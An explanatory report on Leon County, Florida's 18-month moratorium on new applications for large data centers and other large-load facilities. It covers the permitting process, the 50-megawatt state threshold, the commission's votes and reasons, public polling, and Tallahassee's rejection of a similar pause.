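# Leon County, Florida's 18-Month Pause on Large Data Centers

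## What is a large data center, and who decides whether one can be built in Leon County?

On October 13, 2026, the commissioners of Leon County, Florida, which includes the state capital, Tallahassee, voted unanimously to take no new applications for large data centers for 18 months, according to Harter (2026), *Leon County commissioners approve data center moratorium*, a report for the local television station WTXL. Leon County's *Agenda Search List* officially titles it a moratorium on "Large-Load Customer Facilities, including Large-Scale Data Centers", which seems to also cover other kinds of facilities that use as much electricity.

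A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store and process data, usually for people somewhere else. The computers, called servers, stand in racks and run day and night. Anyone who opens a web page or asks a chatbot a question is using a data center.

In July 2026 WTXL counted four data centers in Tallahassee, all small: EdgeConneX at 1531 Commonwealth Business Drive, Pavlov Media at 215 West Carolina Street, and two under the name of the telecommunications company Lumen, at 619 Mabry Street and 1416 South Adams Street. Small data centers typically serve a city's own networks. They house the equipment that connects one company's cables to another's, and they often store copies of popular material so that a film doesn't have to be sent from Atlanta or Miami each time somebody in town watches it. They need to be near their users and can fit in a modest building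 on a city street.

A large data center built for AI has much weaker ties to the town next to it, because it can train models or answer questions from users across the country wherever there is enough land, power and cable. Axios' *Pasco County weighs moratorium on AI data centers* (2026) describes sprawling campuses with thousands of servers for AI, data storage and cloud computing (computing that customers rent over the internet). In DeSoto County, inland from Florida's southwest coast, a developer proposed a project this year of more than 800 acres (about one and a quarter square miles), according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026). The Leon County pause concerns projects on roughly this scale, not the four addresses in Tallahassee.

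People in the business usually measure a data center's size by its electricity use rather than its acreage. This makes sense because nearly all the power that goes into a server becomes heat, which the operator has to remove with fans, chillers and often water. The power figure is therefore also a rough guide to the noise and the cooling needed. The unit is the megawatt, a rate of electricity use equal to one million watts. A hair dryer on high draws about 1,500 watts, so one megawatt would run roughly 670 hair dryers at once.

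There is no natural cutoff for a "large" data center, so lawmakers have to pick one. Florida's 2026 law, Senate Bill 484, sets it at 50 megawatts or more of monthly peak load, according to a letter that Putnam County (2026) posted. That is about as much power as 33,000 hair dryers use at once. Palm Beach County's *Large-Scale Data Center Moratorium* (2026) includes a staff survey of other counties' pauses from July 2026, three months before Leon's final vote. It lists Leon at the same 50 megawatts and Pasco County, near Tampa, at 2.5. With a threshold of 50, a 40-megawatt data center would fall outside Leon's pause.

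### Two governments and a shared plan

The seven-member county commission (formally the Board of County Commissioners) and the five-member Tallahassee City Commission control land use in Leon County. They are separate elected governments, though some local politicians want to merge them. In March 2026, the county commission voted 6-1 to hold a nonbinding countywide straw ballot on a merger, according to Tallahassee Reports' *Leon County Commission Meeting Briefs* (2026).

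Each commission can pass ordinances, which are local laws, but an ordinance from one does not automatically apply in the other's territory. Leon County's *Regular Public Meeting Agenda* (2026) for April 14 included a request to schedule a hearing on a charter amendment that would make county ordinances override city ones wherever they conflict. The request suggests that county ordinances do not already prevail everywhere.

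The county commission makes the final local decision on what a landowner may build in the unincorporated area, which is the part of the county outside any city's limits, while the city commission decides for land inside Tallahassee. The county doesn't handle applications for land inside the city, so its pause on accepting them doesn't affect that land. The city commission considered its own pause but rejected it 3-2, WTXL reported.

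The city limit can also move. Annexation puts county land under the city's rules, so a pause on county applications would no longer apply to it. Leon County's *Agenda Regular Public Meeting* (2026), for the July 14 meeting where commissioners took up their staff's report on data centers, also listed two voluntary annexations, in which landowners ask to join the city. One covered 1,741.9 acres in the north of the county, more than twice the size of the DeSoto project. Nothing in the listing connects that land with data centers.

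The two commissions have to work together on one document, the comprehensive plan, which sets out the kinds of land use allowed in each area over the long term. Florida law requires local governments to have one. Tallahassee and Leon County share a plan that they adopted in 1990 and amend every year. The current edition, the Tallahassee-Leon County Planning Department's *Tallahassee-Leon County 2050 Comprehensive Plan* (2026), covers the period to 2050.

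Both commissions vote on changes to the plan, and the votes can be close. The most recent major change updated the chapters on land use and transport. The city commission voted 3-2 to send it forward in September 2025, according to Tallahassee Reports' *Tallahassee City Commission Meeting Briefs* (2025). The county commission adopted it 4-3 that December, after removing four parcels on Old St. Augustine Road, according to Tallahassee Reports' *Leon County Commission Meeting Briefs* (2025). The new land use chapter took effect on January 23, 2026. Six months later, county staff found that neither the plan nor the county's development code addresses data centers or "large load customers" of any size, WTXL reported.

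The plan does contain principles that any data center rules will have to be consistent with. Its introduction puts environmental protection ahead of managing growth. The plan is also based on the idea that development should pay for itself, so that current residents don't subsidize the roads and pipes that newcomers need.

The county and the city each have a land development code, a set of detailed local rules, including zoning, that carries out the comprehensive plan and must be consistent with it. The county's code lists the uses that each zoning district allows and sets building heights, distances from the lot line, stormwater standards and many other requirements.

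### From an idea to a building permit

Without the pause, a company that wanted to build a large data center on unincorporated land would go through the county's ordinary development process. County staff described that process in October 2022 in Leon County's *Workshop on Policies and Process for Land Use Changes and Land Development* (2022), though details may have changed since then.

The company first has to check its idea against the comprehensive plan. The plan's Future Land Use Map assigns every property in the county a category that allows certain uses. If the idea doesn't fit, the company can change it, look for other land, or apply for a plan amendment, which the planning department handles in a yearly cycle. The plan also marks out an Urban Services Area, where roads, water and sewers exist or are on the way. Land outside that area is mostly meant for farming, natural resources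 and very low-density housing. A company that wants several hundred acres in one piece would probably look at rural land, and so would probably need an amendment first.

Next, the zoning district has to allow the use. If it doesn't, the company can apply for a rezoning. The Planning Commission, a separate body that usually meets once a month, recommends approval or denial, and the county commission considers the case at a public hearing. A company that needs both a plan amendment and a rezoning often applies for them together.

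Once the plan and the zoning are in order, the company applies for a certificate called a Permitted Use Verification. It shows whether the proposed use is generally consistent with the county's laws and what level of review it faces, and staff usually issue it within 10 to 15 business days. The code's lack of an entry for data centers would start to cause trouble at this step, because staff would have to classify a campus of servers under some other heading or decide that none fits.

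Then the company files its site plan, the detailed layout of the project, and pays for the review. The county has four levels of review:

| Review type | Who approves the site plan | Owners who get notice by mail |
|---|---|---|
| A | County staff | Within 600 feet |
| B | Development Review Committee | Within 800 feet |
| C | County commission | Within 1,000 feet |
| D | County commission, after the Planning Commission checks the project against the comprehensive plan | Within 1,000 feet |

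Homeowners' associations within a mile of a project always get notice. The level of review generally rises with the project's size and intensity, so a large data center would presumably need a C or D review and come before the elected commissioners.

The commissioners can't simply vote no, or at least not safely, because reviews of types B, C and D are quasi-judicial, meaning that the people deciding act somewhat like judges. They have to hear everyone with an interest in the case, disclose the evidence, be free of bias, and apply the standards already in the code. Their decision has to rest on what the law calls "competent substantial evidence". Leon County staff said that political pressure and vocal opposition do not meet that burden unless evidence backs them up. A commissioner's own dislike of data centers is not a lawful ground for refusal either.

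Passing an ordinance, by contrast, is a legislative act. An ordinance applies to everyone, and commissioners have far more freedom to weigh what the community wants when they pass one. If they want noise or water limits specific to data centers, they should write them into the code before anyone files an application.

After the site plan, the company needs an environmental management permit and building permits. The environmental permit covers stormwater, water quality and sensitive land, and staff typically review it alongside the site plan. The company can apply for building permits in the meantime, but the county won't release them until it has approved the environmental permit. Inspections take place during construction.

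A moratorium is a temporary legal stop on accepting or approving a kind of development while the government writes rules for it. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the AI industry, similarly writes in *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* that a city or county usually wants time to update its code or change its zoning. Leon County's moratorium applies at the filing stage. Before the first public hearing, Chaney (2026), in *Leon County neighbors to weigh in on proposed 18-month data center moratorium*, described the proposal as a pause on new data center applications, and Harter used nearly the same words after the final vote. A company can still plan a large data center and talk to landowners, but it can't get an application into review, so the commissioners don't have to judge the project under the current code.

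The pause stops companies from filing applications, rather than only delaying approvals, because Leon County reviews new development under the rules in force on the day the developer applies. Without a pause, a company that filed in November 2026 would have had its project judged by a code with nothing in it about data centers, even if the county wrote new rules the following spring. With the pause, the first large project to file should fall under the new rules, provided that the county has finished them. The commissioners gave staff 12 months to work out possible regulations, according to WFSU's *Leon commissioners to pursue data center moratorium, block Flock camera grant funding* (2026).

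DeSoto County's commissioners approved a one-year moratorium on July 28, 2026, only after rezoning applications for the 800-acre project had been filed. The moratorium does not apply to those applications.

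## What did the commissioners decide, and how did they get there?

On June 9, 2026, Christian Caban, who chaired the county commission, proposed stopping data center projects for one year, six months less than the eventual pause. In a letter released before the meeting, Caban argued that the AI industry was changing faster than public policy could follow, according to WTXL's *Leon County commissioners propose 1-year moratorium on data center projects*. At the June meeting, the commission decided to put the proposal on its next agenda and asked the county attorney what the county would have to do to impose a moratorium legally.

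The June version also seems to have been broader. It would have stopped the "approval of any data center developments" along with "power generation projects" to serve them, according to WTXL's *Leon County moves to pause large-scale data centers*. The same story describes the proposal as a pause on large data centers, so Caban may not have meant to include small ones like the four in Tallahassee, though "any" would literally cover them. The day after the county's meeting, the city commission voted down a similar motion.

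### The July vote

The county commission's next regular meeting was on July 14. Its agenda included a "Report Regarding Data Centers and Consideration of a Moratorium", which Leon County listed under the county administrator, the county attorney and the department that reviews development. Shortly before the meeting, WTXL's *Leon County commissioners to weigh one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* still gave the length as one year. That night, the commissioners voted unanimously for an 18-month moratorium.

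WFSU reported that that vote only began the process. Staff still had to write an ordinance, and the commission had to hold two public hearings on it, before there was a moratorium.

The July vote did not by itself stop a company from filing an application. From July 14 to October 13, Leon County had instructions to its staff and a draft on the way, but no moratorium. Some accounts from that summer give the impression that the pause was already in place. WTXL's *Leon County Commission objects to annexation, halts large data centers* (2026) reports that commissioners "voted to halt all large data center projects for 18 months", though two sentences later it mentions the two hearings that would finalize the pause. Palm Beach County's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026), written for an August 6 hearing on that county's own land development code, lists Leon among local governments that "have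 already adopted moratoriums".

At the same July meeting, the commissioners voted to object to the 1,741.9-acre annexation after staff told them the proposed boundaries didn't meet Florida's requirements. If that land stays outside the city, the county's pause applies to it.

### Why one year became 18 months

Neither WFSU nor WTXL gave a reason for the extra six months, and it isn't clear who suggested them. Staff may have recommended 18 months in their report, in which case the pre-meeting story just repeated the June figure. Or a commissioner may have asked for more time during the discussion.

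The commissioners most likely chose 18 months over a year to leave time to adopt the new rules. They wanted the staff's recommendations before the moratorium expired, and the staff had 12 months to prepare them. A one-year pause would have ended at about the same time, leaving the commission no time to debate the rules, hold hearings and vote. A company could then have filed under the old code before the new rules took effect. An 18-month pause leaves about six months for those steps. This is an inference from the dates, and no commissioner is known to have given this reason.

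### The two hearings and the final vote

The first hearing was scheduled for September 15. Chaney, writing the day before, described it as residents' first chance to comment on the proposal. The hearing must have taken place then, because Leon County titled the October 13 item "Second and Final Public Hearing", and the only other meeting it listed between those dates was a single-item budget hearing on September 22.

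The moratorium moved forward a step at each of four consecutive regular commission meetings, on June 9, July 14, September 15 and October 13. The commission had no regular meeting in August, according to Leon County's *Public Hearing Agenda* (2026), so the two-month gap between the July vote and the first hearing doesn't suggest that anyone was stalling. The final vote came 18 weeks after Caban's proposal.

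The commissioners adopted the ordinance unanimously on October 13, Harter reported that night. The members listed on the Leon County agenda in August were Caban, vice chair David O'Keefe, Carolyn Cummings, Nick Maddox, Rick Minor, Brian Welch and Bill Proctor. In early December, the commission had not yet approved the official minutes, which should show who was present and who made the motion.

### What the ordinance covers

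The ordinance is confirmed to stop new applications for large data centers for 18 months. The size threshold is very likely 50 megawatts. It is unconfirmed how the ordinance treats power plants, pending applications and exemptions, exactly when it takes effect, and whether it can end early or be extended. The ordinance itself, item 24 on the October 13 agenda, is worth reading for anyone with land or a project at stake.

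The best clue to the threshold is the phrase "Large-Load Customer" in the ordinance's title. The phrase comes from Senate Bill 484, the state law with the 50-megawatt cutoff. That law took effect on July 1, 2026, between the commission's June and July meetings, which probably explains why the county replaced Caban's "any data center developments" with the state's term.

The state's definition, which Palm Beach County staff quoted in full, is more precise than "50 megawatts" suggests:

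- **The peak is what counts.** The figure is the highest average load over any 15 minutes in a month. A site that runs at 35 megawatts nearly all the time but averages 52 for a quarter of an hour on one hot afternoon is over the line.
- **The load is a forecast.** The law refers to "anticipated" load, which makes sense for something nobody has built yet. It also means that a local government has to rely on an estimate, and the estimate will often come from the applicant.
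- **Each location counts separately.** A company with two 30-megawatt data centers in different parts of the county would not be a large load customer at either one.
- **Tenants at one location count together.** In a colocation data center, several companies rent space for their own servers in the same building. If three of them needed 20 megawatts each, the total would be 60 and the definition would apply.

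The definition doesn't depend on what the electricity is for, so a factory with the same demand would also qualify.

Leon's ordinance could use the state's term but define it differently, though that would be an odd choice. Its title also treats large-scale data centers as one kind of large-load facility, which implies that the same threshold applies to them. The matching figure in the Palm Beach County table is weaker evidence than it looks. The table predates Leon's first hearing, so it can only reflect what Leon was planning in July, and commissioners can change a draft between hearings.

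Because the threshold is based on forecasts, it is unclear how the pause applies to projects built in phases. If a company applied to build a 45-megawatt data center on a site with room for three more like it, the answer would depend on whether the county counts only the building in the application or everything the company expects to build there. The state's wording, which refers to "anticipated" load at "a single location", seems to favor counting everything, but the county could do that only if the company disclosed its plans.

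It is less clear whether the pause covers power plants. Developers of large data centers sometimes plan their own generators, often because the local utility can't supply enough electricity soon enough. The June proposal would have stopped these projects too, but the October title doesn't mention them. A power plant sells or supplies electricity, so on an ordinary reading it isn't a "large-load customer." A plant included in a data center's site plan would presumably be paused with the rest of the application, but a separate plant on adjacent land might not be, unless the text of the ordinance covers it.

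Harter described Leon's pause only as one on new, large-scale data center applications, which could mean all types of application or only some. The difference matters because, if the pause covered only site plans, a company could spend the 18 months getting its land rezoned and be ready to file as soon as the pause ended. Palm Beach County staff's draft moratorium would prevent this by covering plan amendments, zoning applications and related requests.

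The same Palm Beach draft shows what the other missing terms might look like. It would apply to pending applications unless staff had found them complete before the ordinance took effect. It would exempt properties damaged by three named hurricanes, because of a 2025 state law. It would end as soon as new data center rules took effect, even if the year wasn't up. Leon's terms may be similar or quite different on each point.

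The question of pending applications may make no practical difference. In June, according to WTXL, Caban wanted the county to have its infrastructure in place "before these conversations even begin happening", which suggests that no developer had yet proposed a project. Whether the moratorium can end early matters more. Without a clause allowing that, the county could finish its rules in the fall of 2027 and still have to turn applicants away until the following April, unless the commissioners repealed the moratorium first.

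### When the pause ends, and when the rules are due

Counted from the vote on October 13, 2026, the 18-month pause would end on April 13, 2028. It may end slightly later, because a Florida county normally has 10 days to file a new ordinance with the state, and the ordinance takes effect on filing unless it sets a later date. If Leon County followed the usual process and counts the 18 months from the effective date, the pause began between October 13 and October 23, 2026, and will end between April 13 and April 23, 2028.

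The staff's deadline is less certain, because it depends on when their 12 months began. WFSU reported in July that staff would spend "the next 12 months" on the rules. Taken literally, that means until mid-July 2027, which would leave the commission about nine months to act on the recommendations. But WFSU also described the task as part of the moratorium, which didn't exist until October. If the 12 months began at adoption, they would end on October 13, 2027, leaving the commission about six months.

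Six months should be enough if the commissioners only need to change the county's own land development code. The moratorium took 13 weeks from the July instruction to the final vote, including drafting. The commission typically meets on the second Tuesday of the month, which in April 2028 is the 11th, two days before the earliest date the pause could end. A final vote then could leave only two days to file the new ordinance, which has to be done before it takes effect. If the commissioners aimed for a final vote in March and again held two hearings at consecutive meetings, the first would be in February 2028. They would have roughly four months before that to discuss the staff's draft and send it back for changes.

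The schedule gets tighter if the rules also require changing the comprehensive plan, for instance to say which parts of the county are suitable for large-load facilities. Plan amendments go through a yearly cycle, and the city commission votes on them too. The most recent land use update took effect about four months after the city's vote. If staff expect to need an amendment, they have good reason to start on it well before their 12 months are up.

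The commissioners don't have to adopt what the staff recommend. They asked for "potential regulations", in WFSU's words, and they could tighten them or decide that some kinds of large data center don't belong in the county. If they adopt nothing and let the pause lapse, companies can file under whatever code is then in force.

### Since the vote

The commission has taken no visible action on data centers since October 13. It met on November 17, two weeks after the general election, to install members and reorganize, but Leon County listed no items for that meeting that mention data centers or large-load customers. Staff could be working on the rules without bringing anything to the commission, which would be normal with most of their time remaining.

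The pause is due to end about seven months before the next general election, in November 2028. So unless someone leaves early, the commissioners who held seats after the November 17 meeting will vote on the permanent rules.

One item on the December 8, 2026 agenda may be relevant. Staff are asking the commission to schedule a "First and Only" hearing for March 9, 2027 on "Tier 1 Amendments" to Leon County's land development code. The title doesn't show what the amendments cover. March would be early for data center rules, only five months after the moratorium passed, and the moratorium needed two hearings. Both are weak signs that the amendments deal with something else.

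## Why did the commissioners want a pause, and who had doubts?

When the commissioners voted, no company had publicly proposed a large data center in Leon County. The commissioners spoke of one as a future possibility. In July, for instance, Commissioner Brian Welch talked about what to do "if a proposal came forward", WFSU reported.

It's hard to say how likely a proposal was. An independent website tracks plans for hyperscale data centers (the largest kind) in all 67 Florida counties. Its April profile, *Leon County* (2026), put the county's "data center risk" at 45 out of 100, which the site calls moderate. Plentiful water raised the score, while power and land were less attractive. The site chose its own weights, so the score is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a developer might consider Leon but could also choose somewhere else.

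A company could already have been looking for a site. Florida law lets a business that is considering a site ask economic development agencies, in writing, to keep certain information out of the public record for 12 months. The 2026 data center law ended the option to request another 12 months for projects involving data centers, according to a Florida Senate summary. Sarasota County's staff had received no applications by July either, but had logged one inquiry, according to The Sarasota News Leader's *12-month freeze on any acceptance or approval of data center applications* (2026). It is unknown whether anyone had made a similar inquiry in Leon.

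### Why act before anyone applies

The best argument for an early pause is that a late one may not cover the project people are worried about. DeSoto County's pause followed months of intense public opposition to one project but came too late to apply to it. The same could easily have happened in Leon County, because a company with its paperwork ready could have filed well within the 18 weeks the ordinance took.

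Because no company had applied yet, commissioners could also speak more freely. In June, Caban told WTXL that the moratorium was meant as a message to big companies that "Leon County right now is not for sale". If a site plan had been under review, the applicant's lawyers could have quoted that remark as evidence that the chair had prejudged the case.

WTXL reported that Jackson and Citrus counties already had moratoriums by the time of Caban's proposal, and that commissioners in Wakulla County, just south of Leon, voted unanimously to have staff draft an outright ban. A developer who can't build in one county may try the next, so each new restriction nearby makes an application in Leon a little more likely. No commissioner is on record making this argument, but at least one probably thought of it.

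The lack of a proposal can also be a reason to do nothing. Taylor County, southeast of Tallahassee, had no active proposals either, and Perry Newspapers' *County to talk data centers at workshop* (2026) reports that a motion to start work on a moratorium through the end of the year failed there on a 2-2 commission vote on July 6. Writing an ordinance takes staff time, and Leon's pause will have stopped nothing if no company was going to apply in the next 18 months. It would still have given staff a reason and a deadline to write the missing rules. Waiting to adopt a pause also looks riskier, because the county can lift an unnecessary pause more easily than it can deal with an application that arrives before those rules are written.

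### The commissioners' reasons

Caban made several arguments. One, in the June letter, was that local governments were having to make "long-term land use and utility decisions" before policy had caught up. This worry is reasonable, because a campus and its power lines may stand for decades, while the equipment inside will probably change every few years.

But an 18-month pause won't solve that problem. AI will still be changing in 2028, and rules written for the equipment of 2027 could be out of date soon after the commissioners adopt them. If the letter is right, the county should limit a site's effects on its surroundings, such as its noise at the property line or its daily water use, and let the operator choose the equipment.

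Caban's second argument, also made at the June meeting, was that data centers were "extremely unpopular with taxpayers and voters" and that the commission owed it to those people to gather all the necessary information. But more information may not change public opinion. If staff wrote a very favorable report and voters still hated the idea, its unpopularity would be a reason for a ban rather than a pause.

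By July, Caban was also criticizing data centers directly, telling WTXL that they were "not good for the environment" and were "racking up utility bills in surrounding communities". In the same remarks, though, Caban asked only to slow down and understand the implications first. Caban also wanted the development code and the comprehensive plan to define data centers, a practical request that someone could support without disliking data centers.

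Commissioner Nick Maddox was undecided. WFSU reported that he didn't know enough to say "that I totally do not want them here at all", but was not willing to approve one "right now without more research". He wanted the county to have a better plan for how it would use data centers and where they would go. His interest in location suggests that he could imagine approving one somewhere. Staff can answer that kind of question in 12 months, so his position is the easiest to reconcile with a temporary pause.

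Welch voted for the moratorium but complained that data centers were "the topic du jour of the political class" and that people were "creating a boogeyman out of an idea". He wanted staff to study the benefits as well as the harms, and he was willing to revisit the pause for a project that "benefited our community in a tangible way that we could verify and regulate".

That last condition is hard to apply under the ordinance because a company that thinks its project qualifies can't file an application to prove it. The company would have to make its case to commissioners informally, and unless the ordinance has an exemption that fits, commissioners would presumably have to amend or repeal it before staff could review the project. It is also hard for the county to verify a developer's claims before the data center exists. The county could ask for a written commitment on jobs or water use, with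 penalties for missing it, but a forecast in a developer's presentation wouldn't meet Welch's test.

The other four commissioners' individual reasons are less clear. In June, several commissioners said a pause would give the county time to discuss the long-term effects and to prepare in case it decided to go ahead, according to WTXL, which did not name them. After the July vote, WTXL reported that the county's "leaders" were concerned about heavy water use and harm to the environment. By mid-September, commissioners had been looking into noise as well as water and power, according to Chaney.

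It is also unclear who spoke at the September and October hearings, and whether anyone spoke against the ordinance. The minutes should help answer this. According to Leon County, the September 15 minutes went to the commissioners for approval on November 17, and the October 13 minutes are on the December 8 agenda.

### Residents, campaigners and business

Kim Ross of the environmental group Rethink Energy Florida shared Caban's concerns about energy and water, and also complained about secrecy. "We don't hear about data centers until they're already being built oftentimes," Ross told WTXL in June. She said neighborhoods get no say.

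Ross overstates what would happen in Leon County, because neighbors would learn about a large project during the county's review, before construction. But Ross is partly right about the months before the review. Under the state's confidentiality rule, a company could choose its land and settle most of its plans while the agencies it was dealing with kept the details private, so residents would first hear of the project when it was already well advanced. The moratorium doesn't change this, and residents may learn little about any private talks until the county accepts applications again.

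Scott Hannahs, a retiree whom WTXL interviewed before the July vote, worried about noise from a data center nearby and about overuse of the aquifer, the underground water-bearing rock that supplies local drinking water. Hannahs also wondered whether residents would be "on the hook" for another power plant or have to live with its carbon footprint. On what the county would get in return, Hannahs said, "The benefits? I don't see much."

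Supporters of data centers usually answer that question with jobs and tax revenue. WTXL's stories cited the Pew Research Center, which has written that states offer data centers financial incentives in the hope of construction jobs, local taxes and later business. But Hannahs would still need to know whether a given project would pay off for Leon County, which would depend on things like how many permanent jobs it created and what tax breaks it received.

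Eddie Gonzalez Loumiet, who chairs both the company Ruvos and the Greater Tallahassee Chamber of Commerce, was the most prominent local business voice. He didn't ask the commissioners to vote no. He saw the moratorium as a chance to learn about the impact of data centers, provided that the private sector was included. But he didn't want a sign on the county's front door "that says we're closed for business". He suggested inviting data center companies to send experts, and telling them frankly about the limits of local infrastructure.

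This concern about reputation is difficult to test. A pause aimed at very large electricity users shouldn't matter to a software firm or a restaurant chain, but some businesses may not read past the headline. His suggestion is easy to follow, however. Data center companies know more than county staff about cooling systems and backup generators. They also have an obvious interest in loose rules, so staff would need to check what they hear against other sources.

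A much harsher argument against pauses came from outside Leon County. When Citrus County adopted its 12-month moratorium, Jenn Pellegrino, president of the group Defend Forgotten America Action, said it would "shut the door on billions of dollars in private investment". Pellegrino also predicted the loss of hundreds of well-paid jobs and of tax revenue that could ease the burden on working families, according to Floridian Press' *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons*.

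A county can lose a project to a year's delay if the developer has another site, so the argument has some force where a real project is waiting. In Leon, nobody had announced a project and the number of jobs at stake was unknown, which may be why Gonzalez Loumiet's objection was so much milder.

### How unpopular are data centers?

Caban's claim about voters has good support in national polls. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their local area, with 48% strongly opposed and 7% strongly in favor. Gallup conducted the survey on March 2–18, 2026, as part of a regular series for which it usually interviews about 1,000 adults by phone.

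Gallup modeled its data center question on one it has asked since 2001 about building a nuclear power plant nearby. In the same March survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, a smaller share than opposed a local data center. Opposition to a nuclear plant has never gone above 63% in Gallup's polling.

There is no known poll of Leon County residents on the question. The nearest figure is probably Gallup's 75% opposition across the South, and Gallup found no meaningful difference between urban and rural areas. A second national survey, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, found 65% of more than 3,200 adults opposed. Unless Leon is quite unusual, Caban is right about which side most residents are on.

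It's less clear what those residents want the county to do. Gallup asked about construction, not about a moratorium, and someone who opposes a data center may want a ban or just strict rules. The question also didn't offer conditions, such as a company paying for all the power equipment it needs, that might have led some opponents to say yes.

Few of the people answering had direct experience, either. Fortune (2026) reported that only 23% of Americans think there might be a data center near their home, including 8% who are sure of it. People can sensibly object to a data center without having lived near one, but their views may shift in either direction as they learn more. Support for a local data center has already fallen to about 20%, from a little under half in polls six months earlier, according to the University of Virginia researchers. A commission that based permanent rules on this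 year's polls could find that opinion had moved again by 2028.

The reasons people gave are more useful than the totals to the staff who have to write those rules. Gallup asked for reasons in an open-ended question in a separate web survey in April. Half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About one in five mentioned quality of life, such as traffic or a better use for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs, including higher utility bills. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs, but only 13% mentioned tax revenue.

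### A pause or a ban?

A county could try to address some of these objections with rules. It can require a wide strip of land between a data center and the nearest house, or set a noise limit at the boundary. It may be able to make approval depend on how much water a project uses and where the water comes from. People with these concerns have a good reason to want a pause, but only until the rules are in place and seem to work.

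Other objections would remain whatever rules the county wrote. A noise limit, for example, doesn't reduce a power plant's carbon emissions. Gallup also found opponents whose main concern was AI itself, and requiring better landscaping would hardly satisfy them. People who give the most weight to objections like these have reason to want a ban, and they can realistically hope that an 18-month pause will lead to one. The town of Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium and later banned data centers above 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute. Sarasota County's commissioners agreed unanimously that they didn't want large data centers, but chose a 12-month freeze as their first step.

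On October 13, Leon's commissioners had to decide whether the county should accept applications before it had rules for them, so they did not have to choose between these aims. Maddox could support the pause because he didn't know enough yet, and Welch could support it while hoping for a good project. A commissioner who never wanted a large data center in the county would have voted the same way.

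The vote was also politically easy. No applicant stood to lose money, the chair of the chamber of commerce had not asked commissioners to vote no, and the general election was three weeks away. Gallup had warned that politicians who favor data centers in their area are probably taking a political risk. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of how firmly any one commissioner opposes data centers.

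These differences will matter once staff bring back a draft. If the draft allowed large data centers in a few industrial areas, with limits on noise and water, it might answer Maddox's questions about where they would go. Welch could support it if the county had a way to enforce companies' promises. Caban's questions about water and the power grid might also have answers by then, but the argument about voters would still apply if the polls hadn't changed.

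## Why did the city of Tallahassee refuse a similar pause?

Tallahassee's city commissioners rejected a pause because the majority thought the city didn't need one. Commissioner Jeremy Matlow moved for a moratorium on June 10, 2026, the day after Caban proposed one to the county, and lost 3-2. The three who opposed it said the city's land code already prevents anyone from building a large data center, WTXL reported.

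WTXL didn't report how each member voted. Matlow presumably voted for the motion, and Commissioner Jack Porter is the most likely second vote, because the two have often been the minority in 3-2 votes on land use. Tallahassee Reports wrote that they opposed the revised land use chapter of the comprehensive plan in December 2025, and its article *City Votes 3-2 to Set Public Hearing for Annexation of 1,700 Acres* (2026) reported that they voted in June against moving a large annexation forward. In another 3-2 vote later that summer, on water and sewer lines, the majority was Mayor Dailey and Commissioners Richardson and Williams-Cox, according to *Protect the Historic Meridian Canopy Road & Lake Jackson* (2026), a campaign page by 1000 Friends of Florida, a group that works on growth and conservation. If the data center vote split the same way, those three defeated the motion. The minutes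 of the June meeting should show how each member voted.

As far as is known, the city commission had not voted on data centers again by early December. News outlets could have missed a staff memo or an informal discussion, but a moratorium ordinance would have needed a public vote.

### Goad and Matlow

City Manager Reese Goad was the main defender of the majority's view. "Local law does not allow for data centers," Goad said, citing the comprehensive plan and the city's land use ordinances. Matlow answered that this was "just incorrect", saying that the land code doesn't define data centers and that other places across the country are putting them on industrial land, which Tallahassee also has.

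A code can exclude a use without naming it, so the missing definition doesn't prove Goad wrong. Matlow's point about industrial land is a stronger objection, because it suggests how a company might win approval for a data center under the existing code.

Two cases elsewhere in Florida give it some support. In Citrus County, the Deltona Corporation wants to rezone nearly 800 acres to expand an industrial park, and the new zoning could eventually allow data centers, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Citrus County moves toward data center pause as concerns grow*. Nobody had announced a data center for that site. In DeSoto County, the proposed project would stand on the site of a decommissioned power plant, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto County approves data center moratorium*. But neither case shows whether Tallahassee's code would let a company build a data center on the city's industrial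 land as it is zoned today.

Goad also said that data centers "cannot exist in Tallahassee today", although four small ones do. Goad most likely meant large data centers, since the commissioners were arguing about those. It would help to know how the city classified the four small ones. If staff approved them as, say, offices or telecommunications facilities, a company proposing a much bigger one could argue that it belongs in the same category. That argument would be weaker if the four opened under older rules.

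A 2025 email from the city's planning department doesn't resolve the dispute either. In the part that WTXL quoted, planners wrote that zoning and land regulations would "need to be amended at the Commissions' direction." This could mean that the commission would have to change the code before anyone could build a data center, which is Goad's position, or that it would have to do so if it wanted to restrict data centers, which is closer to Matlow's. The rest of the email and the question that the planners were answering would probably show which they meant.

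### When does silence amount to a ban?

County staff found that the comprehensive plan the city and county share doesn't address data centers, so Goad can't have been relying on an explicit ban in the plan. Staff reviewed the county's development code, not the city's, but if Matlow is right that the city's code doesn't define data centers, it probably doesn't explicitly ban them either. In that case, Goad must be arguing that the city's rules exclude data centers because they don't mention them.

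Whether that works depends on how the code treats unlisted uses. Suppose somebody wants to open a trampoline park in a city whose code doesn't list trampoline parks. Under a strict code, staff have to reject the proposal until the commission adds them to the list. Under a more flexible code, staff can treat the park as the closest listed use, perhaps indoor recreation, and approve it wherever the code allows that use.

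The code's silence on data centers therefore bars them only if the code forbids unlisted uses and a data center isn't similar enough to a listed use to count as one. Goad would need to show both. WTXL's report of the June debate doesn't include any provision that Goad or the majority cited for either condition.

Alachua County, around Gainesville, has published the kind of argument that Goad would need. Alachua County told worried residents that neither its comprehensive plan nor its land development code allows large-scale data centers. The reasoning goes like this:

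1. When the county adopted its plan and code, it did not list large-scale data centers as a potential use in any zoning district.
2. The code may allow an unlisted use if it is similar to a listed one.
3. Large-scale data centers are not similar to any use the code allows, because of factors such as their size, intensity, operating hours, traffic and demands on public services.
4. A company therefore can't build one unless the county first changes both the plan and the code.

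The argument depends almost entirely on the third step, which is a judgment that a developer could dispute. Traffic is a weak point, because a data center has few employees for its size and may well generate less traffic than a warehouse. Operating hours don't clearly set it apart either if the code already allows factories that run all night. The demand for public services is a much better argument for the county, since few other businesses would need 50 megawatts. But a developer might offer to generate its own power or reuse its cooling water, and then claim that the project was no harder to serve than an ordinary factory.

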